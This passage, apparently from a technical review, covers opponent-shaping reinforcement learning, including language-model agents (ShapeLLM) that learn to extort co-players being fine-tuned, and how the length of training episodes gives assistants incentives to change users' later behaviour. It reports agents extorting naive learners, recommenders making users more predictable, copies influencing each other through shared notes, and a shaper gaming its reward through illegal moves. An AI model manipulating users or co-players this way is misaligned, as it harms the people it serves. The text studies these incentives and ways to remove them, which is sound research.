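Cooijmans and colleagues tested LOLA in the same game, making its single simulated step larger instead of adding steps. LOLA reached the better outcome from slightly more starting points than naive learning did, but increasing the step size barely helped. A larger step only follows the current gradient, while several smaller steps can change direction as the players' policies change. A version of LOLA that assumes its co-player also uses LOLA helped from some starting points but was unstable around the middle of the map. COLA did better but overshot the preferred outcome when the step was large.

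Two differences could explain why looking further ahead helped here but hurt the LOLA agents. The players in this game want the same outcome, so they have less reason to compete over the terms of cooperation. Meta-Value Learning also evaluates policies by where learning will actually lead, including the other player's use of the same method, so its forecasts avoid LOLA's mistake.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained with Meta-Value Learning averaged −1.05 each per round, close to the −1 for full cooperation. This suggests that a conflict of interest alone doesn't stop far-sighted agents from cooperating with each other. They still extorted naive learners, averaging −0.55 while the learners averaged −2.00.

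### One update against a hundred

Lu and colleagues ran a tournament that included LOLA, which looks one update ahead, and M-FOS, which they trained on trials of 100 updates. Cooijmans and colleagues later remeasured many of the pairings. The table gives the scores against naive learners, with the naive learner's score second. In the Chicken Game, each player swerves or drives straight. If only one drives straight, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 1. If both drive straight, each loses 100.

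| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA, original** | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| **LOLA, remeasured** | −1.36, −1.38 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.38, −0.40 |
| **M-FOS, original** | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| **M-FOS, remeasured** | −0.56, −2.02 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |

M-FOS has a clear advantage in the first two games in both sets of measurements. In Chicken, LOLA already earns nearly the maximum of 1 in the original scores, so there is almost no room for a longer horizon to help, but there is plenty of room in the remeasured scores.

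In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is fairly cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection. This keeps the learner's policy oscillating and its average reward below −2. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best reply to it. M-FOS still extorted this co-player but averaged only −0.71, probably because it could no longer exploit a delay in the co-player's learning.

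The difference between −1.30 and −0.51 can't all be put down to the horizon, because M-FOS and LOLA differ in several other ways.

- **Prior training.** M-FOS trains over many trials before the one that produces its score. LOLA applies a fixed rule and learns nothing from earlier trials.
- **Freedom of action.** M-FOS can switch to any policy in the next episode, while LOLA can move only as far as one gradient step takes it.
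- **Choice of optimizer.** Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a policy gradient method and a genetic algorithm, and reported the better result for each pairing.

The choice of optimizer matters little against naive learners, since M-FOS scored higher than LOLA with either one, but it determines the outcome against LOLA itself. LOLA averaged −2.09 against the agent trained with the genetic algorithm, and the claim that M-FOS exploits LOLA is based on this result. It averaged −1.02 against the policy gradient agent, and both players cooperated. Cooijmans and colleagues measured −1.02 for each side.

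Other methods help isolate the effect of the horizon. M-MAML also optimizes over 100 updates but chooses only its starting policy, usually one close to tit-for-tat. It did barely better than LOLA against a naive learner. Meta-Value Learning changes its policy gradually, as LOLA does, but each step aims to increase long-run value, and it averaged −0.55. A long horizon therefore seems to account for much of M-FOS's advantage, provided the agent can act on it throughout the trial. However, Meta-Value Learning also trains its value estimates in advance, which LOLA does not, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the horizon's effect.

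In Chicken, the agent with the longer horizon lost because its opponent committed first. M-FOS averaged −0.94 against LOLA, which averaged 0.87. M-FOS started each trial with a random policy, and after a single update LOLA usually drove straight with high probability, leaving M-FOS to swerve. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

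LOLA's short horizon did not prevent conflict in Chicken either. In the original tournament, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because both kept driving straight. Cooijmans and colleagues measured only −1.64, but this was still worse than any other pairing they reported for the game. A look-ahead of one or two steps led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is not safe in every game.

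### Pools with and without naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues found that agents with long trials learned to cooperate with each other when the training pool also included naive learners, but defected when it contained only learning-aware agents. Both results held in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients and in the sampled version with recurrent networks.

In the sampled version, four agents trained together with COALA-PG on trials of 20 episodes. Each agent had a 75% chance of facing a naive learner, and otherwise faced one of the other three agents. The agents received no information about which kind of opponent they faced. After training, they extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, cooperation failed.

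The number of parameter updates within a trial helps explain the difference. Learning-aware agents update their parameters only between trials, so a 20-episode trial between two of them contains no updates. They could still influence each other's adaptation through memory, but early in training they adapt little this way, and in the exact-gradient version they have no memory of earlier episodes. Without naive learners, a long trial therefore gives the agents no evidence that their behavior affects what a co-player learns, and the usual incentive to defect remains.

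Adding naive learners can lead even agents that start out defecting to cooperate. In the exact-gradient version, Meulemans and colleagues started the agents with only a 1% chance of cooperating. The agents first learned to reward naive learners for cooperating. Cooperating with each other then increased their reward too, and after a delay they cooperated fully. Agents that started with tit-for-tat also changed their policies, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but they kept cooperating fully with each other.

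The naive learners do not have to stay in the training pool. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS only against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. These agents averaged −1.01 against each other. Meulemans and colleagues saw the same change after training two agents to extort naive learners and then training them against each other.

Agents can learn to cooperate without especially long trials. In CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game, Meulemans and colleagues used trials of just five episodes with a mixed pool. Compared with agents trained using the other gradient rules, those trained with COALA-PG earned more when playing each other, shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often.

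Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without separating agents into fast naive learners and slow learning-aware ones. Each agent was both, a naive learner through its memory and a shaping agent through its slower weight updates. The agents adapt to an opponent within a single episode, which leaves them open to extortion. Training in a mixed pool therefore favored extortionate policies, and agents that tried to extort each other ended up cooperating. Unlike the LOLA agents with long look-aheads, every agent trained against opponents that really were trying to extort it.

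### Higher rewards for both players

In the prisoner's dilemma gridworld ("IPD in the Matrix"), shaping raised both players' rewards from about 5.6 per episode to about 22. Khan and colleagues traced this to the first 20 episodes of a trial, when Shaper picks up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This leaves its co-player with mostly "cooperate" coins, so the co-player earns its first rewards while holding a cooperative mix and learns to collect that mix again. By the end, about 40% of Shaper's coins and 60% of its co-player's were "cooperate" coins, compared with about 10% for pairs of naive learners.

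Khan and colleagues also tested whether a skilled partner alone could explain the improvement. They fully trained a naive learner, froze it, and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen agent earned 6.3 and the new learner 7.0, so skill alone explains little of the gain.

The methods differed more in how they divided the reward than in how much they produced.

| | Agent | Co-player | Total |
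|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | 22.4 | 21.5 | 43.9 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 16.2 | 24.4 | 40.5 |
| **M-FOS, evolution strategies** | 15.5 | 23.9 | 39.4 |
| **Two naive learners** | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

Shaper's co-player earned slightly less than the co-players of the other two methods, but four times as much as it would have without shaping. The comparison is between agents trained on trials of 500 episodes and agents with no shaping incentive, so it does not measure how the benefit grows with trial length.

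The benefit also depends on the co-player being naive. Khan and colleagues took agents that had trained only against naive learners and paired them with each other, without further parameter updates. Each number is the per-episode reward of the agent named on the left.

| | Against Shaper | Against Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | 16.5 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 20.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
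| **M-FOS** | 5.1 | 1.4 | 16.3 |

Two Good Shepherd agents earned nothing, and a Good Shepherd paired with M-FOS did almost as badly, while naive learners earned 5.6 without shaping. Shaper and the Good Shepherd did very well together. The results come from only five seeds, but the differences are large. They show that a designer can't predict how two shaping agents will behave toward each other from how each behaves toward a naive learner.

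### Trials longer than those used in training

Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper on extended trials in two games besides the prisoner's dilemma gridworld mentioned earlier. They continued each trial until rewards settled, which took 1,000 episodes in the gridworld matrix games and 5,000 in CoinGame, where that was more than eight times the training length. Shaper's score comes first.

| | Main evaluation | Extended trial |
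|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma gridworld** | 22.4, 21.5 | 21.9, 22.4 |
| **Matching pennies gridworld** | 0.14, −0.14 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| **CoinGame** | 4.6, −3.4 | 5.2, −4.8 |

Shaper kept its advantage in both competitive results, and both players kept their high rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. The small changes in that game are within the reported variation between runs. In CoinGame, the co-player did worse when it had longer to learn.

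The same was true of the other shaping methods in the prisoner's dilemma gridworld. M-FOS trained with evolution strategies fell from 15.5 to 14.7 and the Good Shepherd from 16.2 to 15.4, while their co-players gained about one point each. These differences are too small to show that the co-players were slowly learning to resist.

Shaper kept playing throughout these tests, so they show that it could maintain its influence, but not whether that influence would last without it. Testing this would require removing Shaper partway through, letting the co-player continue learning with a different player, and seeing how long the co-player's habits lasted.

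Garcia Segura and colleagues found that their language-model agents kept their advantage when games lasted 50 or 100 rounds instead of the 20 used in training. This is a different test from lengthening the trials, because adding rounds to an episode does not by itself add co-player updates that count toward the objective.

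## Setting trials for language-model agents

A recurrent agent such as Shaper carries its memory from one episode to the next in a hidden state, whereas a language model carries it as text. That text, either a full transcript or a summary of earlier episodes, has to be in the model's context window, which is the text it can process at once. A reviewer can therefore read exactly what carried over, and leaving the text out of the next prompt wipes the memory. If an agent can save files, its notes survive a fresh prompt unless the program deletes them too.

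If the co-player is also a language model, its updates are fine-tuning steps, which change its weights using the episodes it has just played.

### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues built a method called ShapeLLM to test whether one language model can shape another's fine-tuning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, and made each move by producing a single letter. The researchers used PPO, a common policy gradient method, to train only a small set of weights added to each copy.

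In each trial, the pair played five games in parallel, for five episodes of 20 rounds each. After every episode, the naive learner updated on the 100 rounds it had just played, which by its settings meant ten small gradient steps. The shaper updated only after the fifth episode, to raise its undiscounted reward over the whole trial.

The naive learner's prompt contained the payoffs and, from the second round of each episode, both players' moves in the previous round. It saw only five different prompts, so its policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of outcomes since the start of the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Neither the count nor the shaper's record of the previous moves reset between episodes, so the shaper's prompt did not show where one episode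 ended and the next began.

A count keeps the prompt short however long the trial lasts, but it loses the order of events. A co-player that cooperates ten times in the first episode and never in the second produces the same count as one that does the reverse, so a shaper that sees only the count can't tell whether its co-player is becoming more or less cooperative. The shaper can still tell roughly how much of the trial has passed, which it needs to know to stop making concessions near the end, because the entries add up to the number of earlier rounds.

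### Results in five games

The table gives average rewards per round after training, with the shaper's score first in the last column. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
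| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| **Cooperative prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma scores imply that the shaper defected against a cooperating co-player in about 97% of rounds. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and finally cut it to almost zero.

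A naive learner should eventually respond to constant defection by defecting too. This one may not have done so because it had almost stopped producing the letter for defection, so its updates contained little evidence that defecting would score better. A variant of the experiment makes this plausible. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the two actions in the opposite order, both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs neither policy changed. After they added a temporary bonus for randomness, the shaper won 3.99 to 0.02.

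In Chicken, when one player drives straight and the other swerves, the first earns 3 and the second earns 1. Each pair of naive learners settled on one of the two outcomes in which only one player swerves, and the average of 2.00 reflects an even split between those two outcomes. The shaper quickly stopped swerving and got the outcome in which it earns 3.

Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt. In this game, players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Hunting hare is safe but earns less than 4. Two naive learners ended up hunting hare in nine of ten runs, while every run with a shaper ended with both players hunting stag. The shaper had the same payoffs as its co-player, so it needed no extra reward for helping.

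For the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the co-player's payoffs unchanged. Both players then cooperated in nearly every round. The researchers had considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but then the shaper would have a reason to cooperate whatever the co-player did, and the co-player would do best by defecting. With the payoffs they chose, the shaper still loses a point by cooperating with a defector, so it has a reason to make its cooperation conditional.

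The three competitive results held when co-players started with other policies. The models' initial behavior depends heavily on which letters stand for the moves, so the researchers searched 325 pairs of letters for co-players that began by choosing the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. New shapers trained against these co-players averaged 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in Chicken. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the prisoner's dilemma score to 3.50, still well above the payoff for mutual cooperation.

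### What the ShapeLLM experiments leave open

Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the number of rounds per game, and only after training. They kept the number of episodes in a trial fixed, so their results do not show how shaping by language models depends on trial length.

The researchers tested whether a richer prompt explains the shaper's success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes that restarted with each episode. Scores barely changed in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In Chicken, the player with the count won 2.60 to 1.38. But when the researchers changed the co-player's letters, which also changed its starting behavior, the player with the count lost 1.00 to 3.00 in every run. A shaper trained against a co-player with the same letters won 2.99 to 1.01.

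The test rules out a within-episode count as the explanation, but the player with the count differed from the shaper in several other ways. Its memory did not carry over between episodes, it maximized reward for one episode at a time, and it updated five times as often. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, its learning rate was also ten times the shaper's. An agent that changes slowly can gain an advantage in Chicken without an incentive to shape, because a faster learner adapts to it first. Training an agent with the shaper's prompts, learning rate and update schedule on single-episode rewards would isolate the effect of summing rewards over the trial.

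A third-party summary of the conference version of the paper by Garcia Segura and colleagues reports a more direct test of memory, in which shaping failed in the prisoner's dilemma when the record of earlier episodes was removed. This would contrast with the Good Shepherd, which learned to shape without remembering earlier episodes. The summary, which gives no scores, also reports that shaping worked with a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

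ShapeLLM also appears to differ from Shaper in letting the naive learner keep its weights from one trial to the next. The paper describes initializing both players at the start of training, not at the start of each trial, and it evaluates pairs that trained together. If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs was one trial, the naive learner updated at least 1,000 times, though each trial's reward reflected the effects of only four of those updates on later play. Most of the shaper's influence built up across trials, outside the reward sum for any single trial. Khan and colleagues tested Shaper on new naive learners, but the ShapeLLM scores measure play at the end of a long joint training run, so they don't show what a trained shaper could do to an unfamiliar model in five episodes.

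The weighting of parallel games may also have weakened the incentive. The naive learner updates on all five games, but the return in the paper sums the shaper's reward in only one. If the code follows that formula, a first-episode concession gets the same credit as in a correctly weighted trial of 1.8 episodes. The concession from the earlier example would then have a net value of −0.68, compared with +0.6 under correct weights. The shaper succeeded anyway, perhaps because its co-player cooperated often at the start and needed little shaping.

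The longer sum also made training less stable. PPO relies on estimates of future reward, and the shaper had to predict totals ranging from one round's reward to a whole trial's. At first, errors in these predictions dominated the training signal. Some shapers learned to make illegal moves, apparently because the resulting penalties were easier to predict than real rewards. Cutting the weight on prediction errors from 0.2 to 0.003 or less fixed this. The researchers tuned this weight and two other settings separately for different games and co-players, so a designer should expect to do the same.

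### Training over several attempts at a task

Other researchers have trained language models on reward from several episodes without a learning co-player. Their work shows that training methods for long trials work with language models, but it is not evidence of shaping.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which gives a model up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next prompt includes the reflection and a record of the attempt. Training credits each action with the rewards from later attempts, using a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. It also credits each reflection with the next attempt's reward, so the model also learns to write useful reflections.

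LaMer trained Qwen3-4B this way on puzzles, a simulated shopping site and household tasks described in text. In Minesweeper, the resulting model succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained on single attempts. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other model. An objective that rewards early exploration should produce this pattern of a lower first score and a higher final one.

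LaMer's results also bear on what to carry over. The table gives success rates within three attempts for three kinds of memory.

| | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records of attempts only** | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| **Reflections only** | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| **Both** | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone did best in all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give the model more focused guidance than a full record does. A program that deletes transcripts but keeps summaries may therefore preserve most of the useful memory, or even improve it.

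*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these systems to a multi-agent setting. It trained Qwen3-4B on three-episode trials, with reflections carried over and a discount of 0.6 between episodes. In tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, the model faced one opponent per trial and had to work out how that opponent played. The opponents followed fixed strategies, such as random moves or a search algorithm, so the model could learn to exploit them but not to influence a co-player's learning. By the last episode, the model beat one search-based tic-tac-toe opponent 67.2% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the best model trained on single episodes.

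Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used a simpler design. Their method, ORBIT, places the full transcript of three episodes in the context window and rewards the model for the number of episodes it completes successfully, with no discount. They trained Qwen3 models on five games and tested them on two others. In the third episode of Mastermind, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% after single-episode training and 27% with no extra training. In the maze game, the figures were 55%, 45% and 22%. None of the games included another learner. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the opponent drew its moves from a distribution that the model had to infer.

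Full transcripts also limit trial length. The context window in these experiments held 32,768 tokens, so Lin and colleagues limited trials to three episodes, and any trial that exceeded the window received no reward.

| | Episodes per trial | Discount between episodes | What carries over | Does anyone else update parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ShapeLLM** | 5 | None | Counts of outcomes, last moves | Yes, after every episode |
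| **LaMer** | Up to 3 | 0.6 by default | Reflections and records of attempts | No |
| **MAGE** | 3 | 0.6 | Reflections | No |
| **ORBIT** | 3 | None | Full transcript | No |

### If these objectives met a learning co-player

Replacing the fixed task with a co-player that learns between episodes could turn these training methods into shaping methods. The strength of the incentive to shape the co-player would depend on how each method counts later reward.

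One option is to reward only the final episode. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a way to let a model explore in earlier episodes without being judged on them, and warns that summing reward over all episodes can make a model settle for locally greedy behavior. MAGE aims for the same effect by rewarding each episode's improvement over the previous one. Write R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the three episodes' returns. Without a discount, the improvements add up to the last return:

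R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

With MAGE's discount, they no longer cancel completely. An action in the second episode gets credit for

(R₂ − R₁) + 0.6(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₂ + 0.6R₃ − R₁

and the action can't affect R₁. So 40% of the weight stays on the second episode's own reward, and the model is not free to ignore it.

Suppose a co-player updates after every episode, and a concession loses 1 point immediately but gains a fixed amount in each later episode. The table shows how large that amount must be for the concession to yield a net gain in a three-episode trial, ignoring discounting within episodes.

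| Objective | Concession in episode 1 | Concession in episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each episode's own reward** | Never pays | Never pays |
| **Sum, discounted by 0.6 (LaMer)** | Above 1.04 | Above 1.67 |
| **Improvements, discounted by 0.6 (MAGE)** | Above 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
| **Undiscounted sum (ORBIT)** | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
| **Final episode only** | Any gain | Any gain |

In the running example, the gain of 0.4 is enough to justify shaping only under the last objective, which rewards the final episode alone. That objective ignores whatever the agent gave up in earlier episodes, so it encourages shaping even in a trial of two episodes. The choice of objective matters a great deal when another player is learning, even though it looks harmless when the task is a maze.

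LaMer would give an agent less incentive to influence a co-player than the table suggests. Its trials end at the first success, so the agent could benefit from that influence only after a failed episode.

Yang and colleagues found that improvements worked better than an ordinary discounted sum, especially on the shopping site. The size of the advantage is uncertain because they measured a 70.3% success rate for LaMer on that site, far below the 89.1% that Jiang and colleagues reported, although the two teams ran their models under different settings.

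### Sessions, users and copies

For an assistant that meets the same people repeatedly, a session corresponds to an episode. The designer first has to decide when to clear what the assistant knows about earlier sessions. Starting a new conversation removes the transcript, but saved summaries, files and notes in shared tools can still carry information across. Clearing these, like resetting a hidden state, does not remove an incentive to influence the user if training sums reward across sessions.

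Whether an action gets credit for its effects on later episodes depends on the unit that the training algorithm scores. ORBIT compares whole trials and gives every action in a trial the same credit, so an action in the first episode gets credit for success in the third. Scoring each episode separately would prevent this, provided the score depends only on that episode. If a company scores a conversation by whether the user returns the next day, the assistant gets credit for changing the user's later behavior, even though each training example contains only one conversation.

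The designer also needs to know who adapts between sessions. A human user can form a habit overnight, even though there is no fine-tuning step to count. A simulated user with a fixed profile doesn't adapt, so training with one gives the assistant no practice at influencing how people change. Simulated users that remember earlier sessions can adapt, even if their weights stay frozen.

If a co-player learns by fine-tuning, the designer needs to know its update schedule. If the assistant meets another company's model every day and that model updates once a week, some three-day trials will span an update. If the other model learns from thousands of conversations at once, the weighting problem from parallel games occurs on a much larger scale. That problem does not arise with a user who learns only from their own sessions.

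Copies of the assistant can also influence one another. Even if their shared weights change only between trials, a note that one copy writes in a shared notebook today can change what the others do tomorrow. When training adds up reward across those days, it can reinforce writing notes for their effect on the other copies.

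## Keeping a co-player's learning outside the objective

If training never rewards an assistant for what its users do after adapting to it, training gives it no reason to change them. This is the main argument for leaving a co-player's learning out of the objective, and it applies whether the co-player is a person or someone else's program. Shaping agents have won at matching pennies, where every gain is the co-player's loss, and have extorted naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. They did so by maximizing their own reward over a long trial, without being rewarded for doing harm.

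However, agents without this incentive often do badly together. Naive learners tend to defect against each other, and so do language models trained on single episodes. Including a co-player's learning in the objective has led agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to hunt stag together. But it can also produce extortion, depending on the payoffs and on which other agents are in the training pool.

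A short horizon can also miss harm that comes later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but erodes users' trust. A recommender optimized one step at a time does best by showing clickbait, even though avoiding it is better over a longer horizon.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the short horizon works better. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns a reward of −100, while leaving him alone earns 10. But seeing one also converts him, and each one he sees after that earns 100. Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 in total and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

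The choice therefore depends largely on who the co-player is. If one designer trains both programs and can check how both fare, including the co-player's learning in the objective is easier to defend. If the co-player is a user or someone else's system, the reward usually doesn't include its interests, and leaving its learning out is the safer default.

Leaving a co-player's learning out of the objective removes an agent's incentive to influence that learning, but the agent can still influence it. Two naive learners push each other toward defection even though neither one's objective includes this effect. Similarly, an assistant can make its users dependent on it just by being convenient.

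### Where to end the sum

A designer who wants to exclude a co-player's learning can proceed in three steps.

1. End the summed return before the co-player's first update. If the co-player updates after every episode, this means setting E to 1 and adding no estimate of later reward at the end. If it adapts within an episode, the sum has to stop earlier still.
2. Clear the agent's memory at the same point, so that value estimates can't give credit for shaping, or write down why it needs to stay. An agent may need it to predict what its co-player will do, as the no-influence version of LILI did.
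3. Search for any other process that keeps, copies or adjusts agents according to results from after the co-player's update. Such a process can reward shaping even if the agent's own training does not.

The last step addresses a possible mismatch between what *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the "intuitive episode" and the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is the period a designer thinks of as one episode, and the incentivized episode is the period over which training actually pressures the model to optimize. Finding out whether they differ requires going through the whole training process in detail.

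### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that even in a very simple game, a learner can fail to pick up a behavior that would improve its performance. The paper calls an incentive present if such a behavior exists. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. In these terms, a short trial hides the incentive to shape a co-player's learning but leaves it present, so a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it.

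In their test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives its reward at each step.

| | It cooperated last step | It defected last step |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates now** | 0 | −1 |
| **It defects now** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In a test run by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The agent's previous action stands in for a co-player that responds to how the agent treated it. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It was trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and a discount of 0, so only the current step's reward counted. An agent passes if it learns to defect, and agents trained this way almost always passed.

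The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, it compared the agents by their reward on the last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their policies, and randomly changed the learning rates. The agents' own training stayed the same, but many of them now cooperated.

Cooperation was more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. It was also more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the selection step to copy. The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents.

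One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer period than the agent's own training does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the policy to raise total reward over the last T steps. The agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. An agent that always cooperates pays 0.5 on each of the T steps and gets back 1 on all but the first, so its net gain over always defecting is

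(T − 1) − 0.5T = 0.5T − 1

This is −0.5 at T = 1, zero at T = 2 and positive from T = 3 onward.

### Cooperation at an interval of one step

Population-based training led agents to cooperate even at T = 1, when each agent's score was a single reward. The length of the interval can't explain this. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. An agent with a steady probability p of cooperating averages

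p − 0.5p − 0.5 = 0.5p − 0.5

per step, which is highest when it always cooperates. The outer loop compares these scores without separating what an agent earned by its current action from what it owes to its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until agent 1 switches to defection. They work through the first two steps. The table continues from there by the same rules and leaves out any further learning by the agents themselves.

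| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Selection after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a copy of agent 1 |
| **2** | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2, so nothing changes |
| **3** | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| **4** | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator, so nothing changes |
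| **5** | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator |

Switching to defection brings a gain for only one step. After that, the defectors score below the steady cooperators, and selection removes them.

To test whether this correlation was enough by itself, the researchers used an agent with no outer loop. The agent used a form of Q-learning that keeps a running average of the immediate reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, and repeated defections earn −0.5 each while repeated cooperation earns 0. The two averages can therefore stay almost equal, and the agent keeps returning to cooperation.

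In 3 of the 5 runs shown in the main results, the Q-learning agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It failed the test in 10 of 30 runs overall, and the behavior persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But without a special start, the agent always learned to defect. In these runs, the researchers gave it an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous action to cooperation. The result shows that a discount of 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior, but it does not show that Q-learning often fails this way.

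A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner guessed two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best guess for both was 0. However, guessing above 0.5 for one made the other exactly 0 at the next step, and so easy to predict. Learners given ordinary gradient training almost never exploited this, but those trained with large populations often did. An outer loop that selects for accuracy can therefore lead even a system that only makes predictions to influence what it predicts.

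### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from its own influence.

1. Place N learners in N separate copies of the environment.
2. Let each learner take one action and receive its reward.
3. Move every learner to the next copy, leaving behind the effects of its action.
4. Repeat this for T steps, then run the outer loop's selection step. If N is greater than T, no learner has returned to a copy it influenced since the last selection.

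In the prisoner's dilemma test, a cooperator still loses 0.5 points, but the learner that arrives after it gets the 1 point, so cooperating improves a competitor's score. Swapping also removes the correlation that caused problems at T = 1, because the previous action in each copy now comes from a different learner.

The method reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents with no outer loop, and it stopped Q-learning from mostly cooperating in every run. It worked less well in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, although N was well above T. Chance may partly explain this. A learner that arrives after a cooperator scores 1 point more whatever it does, so selection is noisy, and a few lucky cooperators can spread quickly through a population of 10.

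A designer who controls the co-players can draw a new one before every episode, so context swapping matters more when fresh co-players are unavailable, as with the users of a real service.

### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news recommender, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article makes them more interested in that type, and users who like what they see visit more often. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by making its users more predictable. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps.

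With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Greater accuracy could explain part of this, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

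Context swapping did not help in the news model. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the copies differ only in whether the last action was cooperation. In the news model, the copies start with the same users, but those users diverge as different recommenders influence them, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in the next. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed.

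*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. At first, users' interests changed less with swapping than without it because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more with swapping. The paper also points out that each recommender eventually returns to every copy, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

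They instead change how the outer loop scores the recommenders. In the simplest version, it calculates each recommender's score as if users still had their original interests, so making users more predictable does not raise the score. This reduced the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

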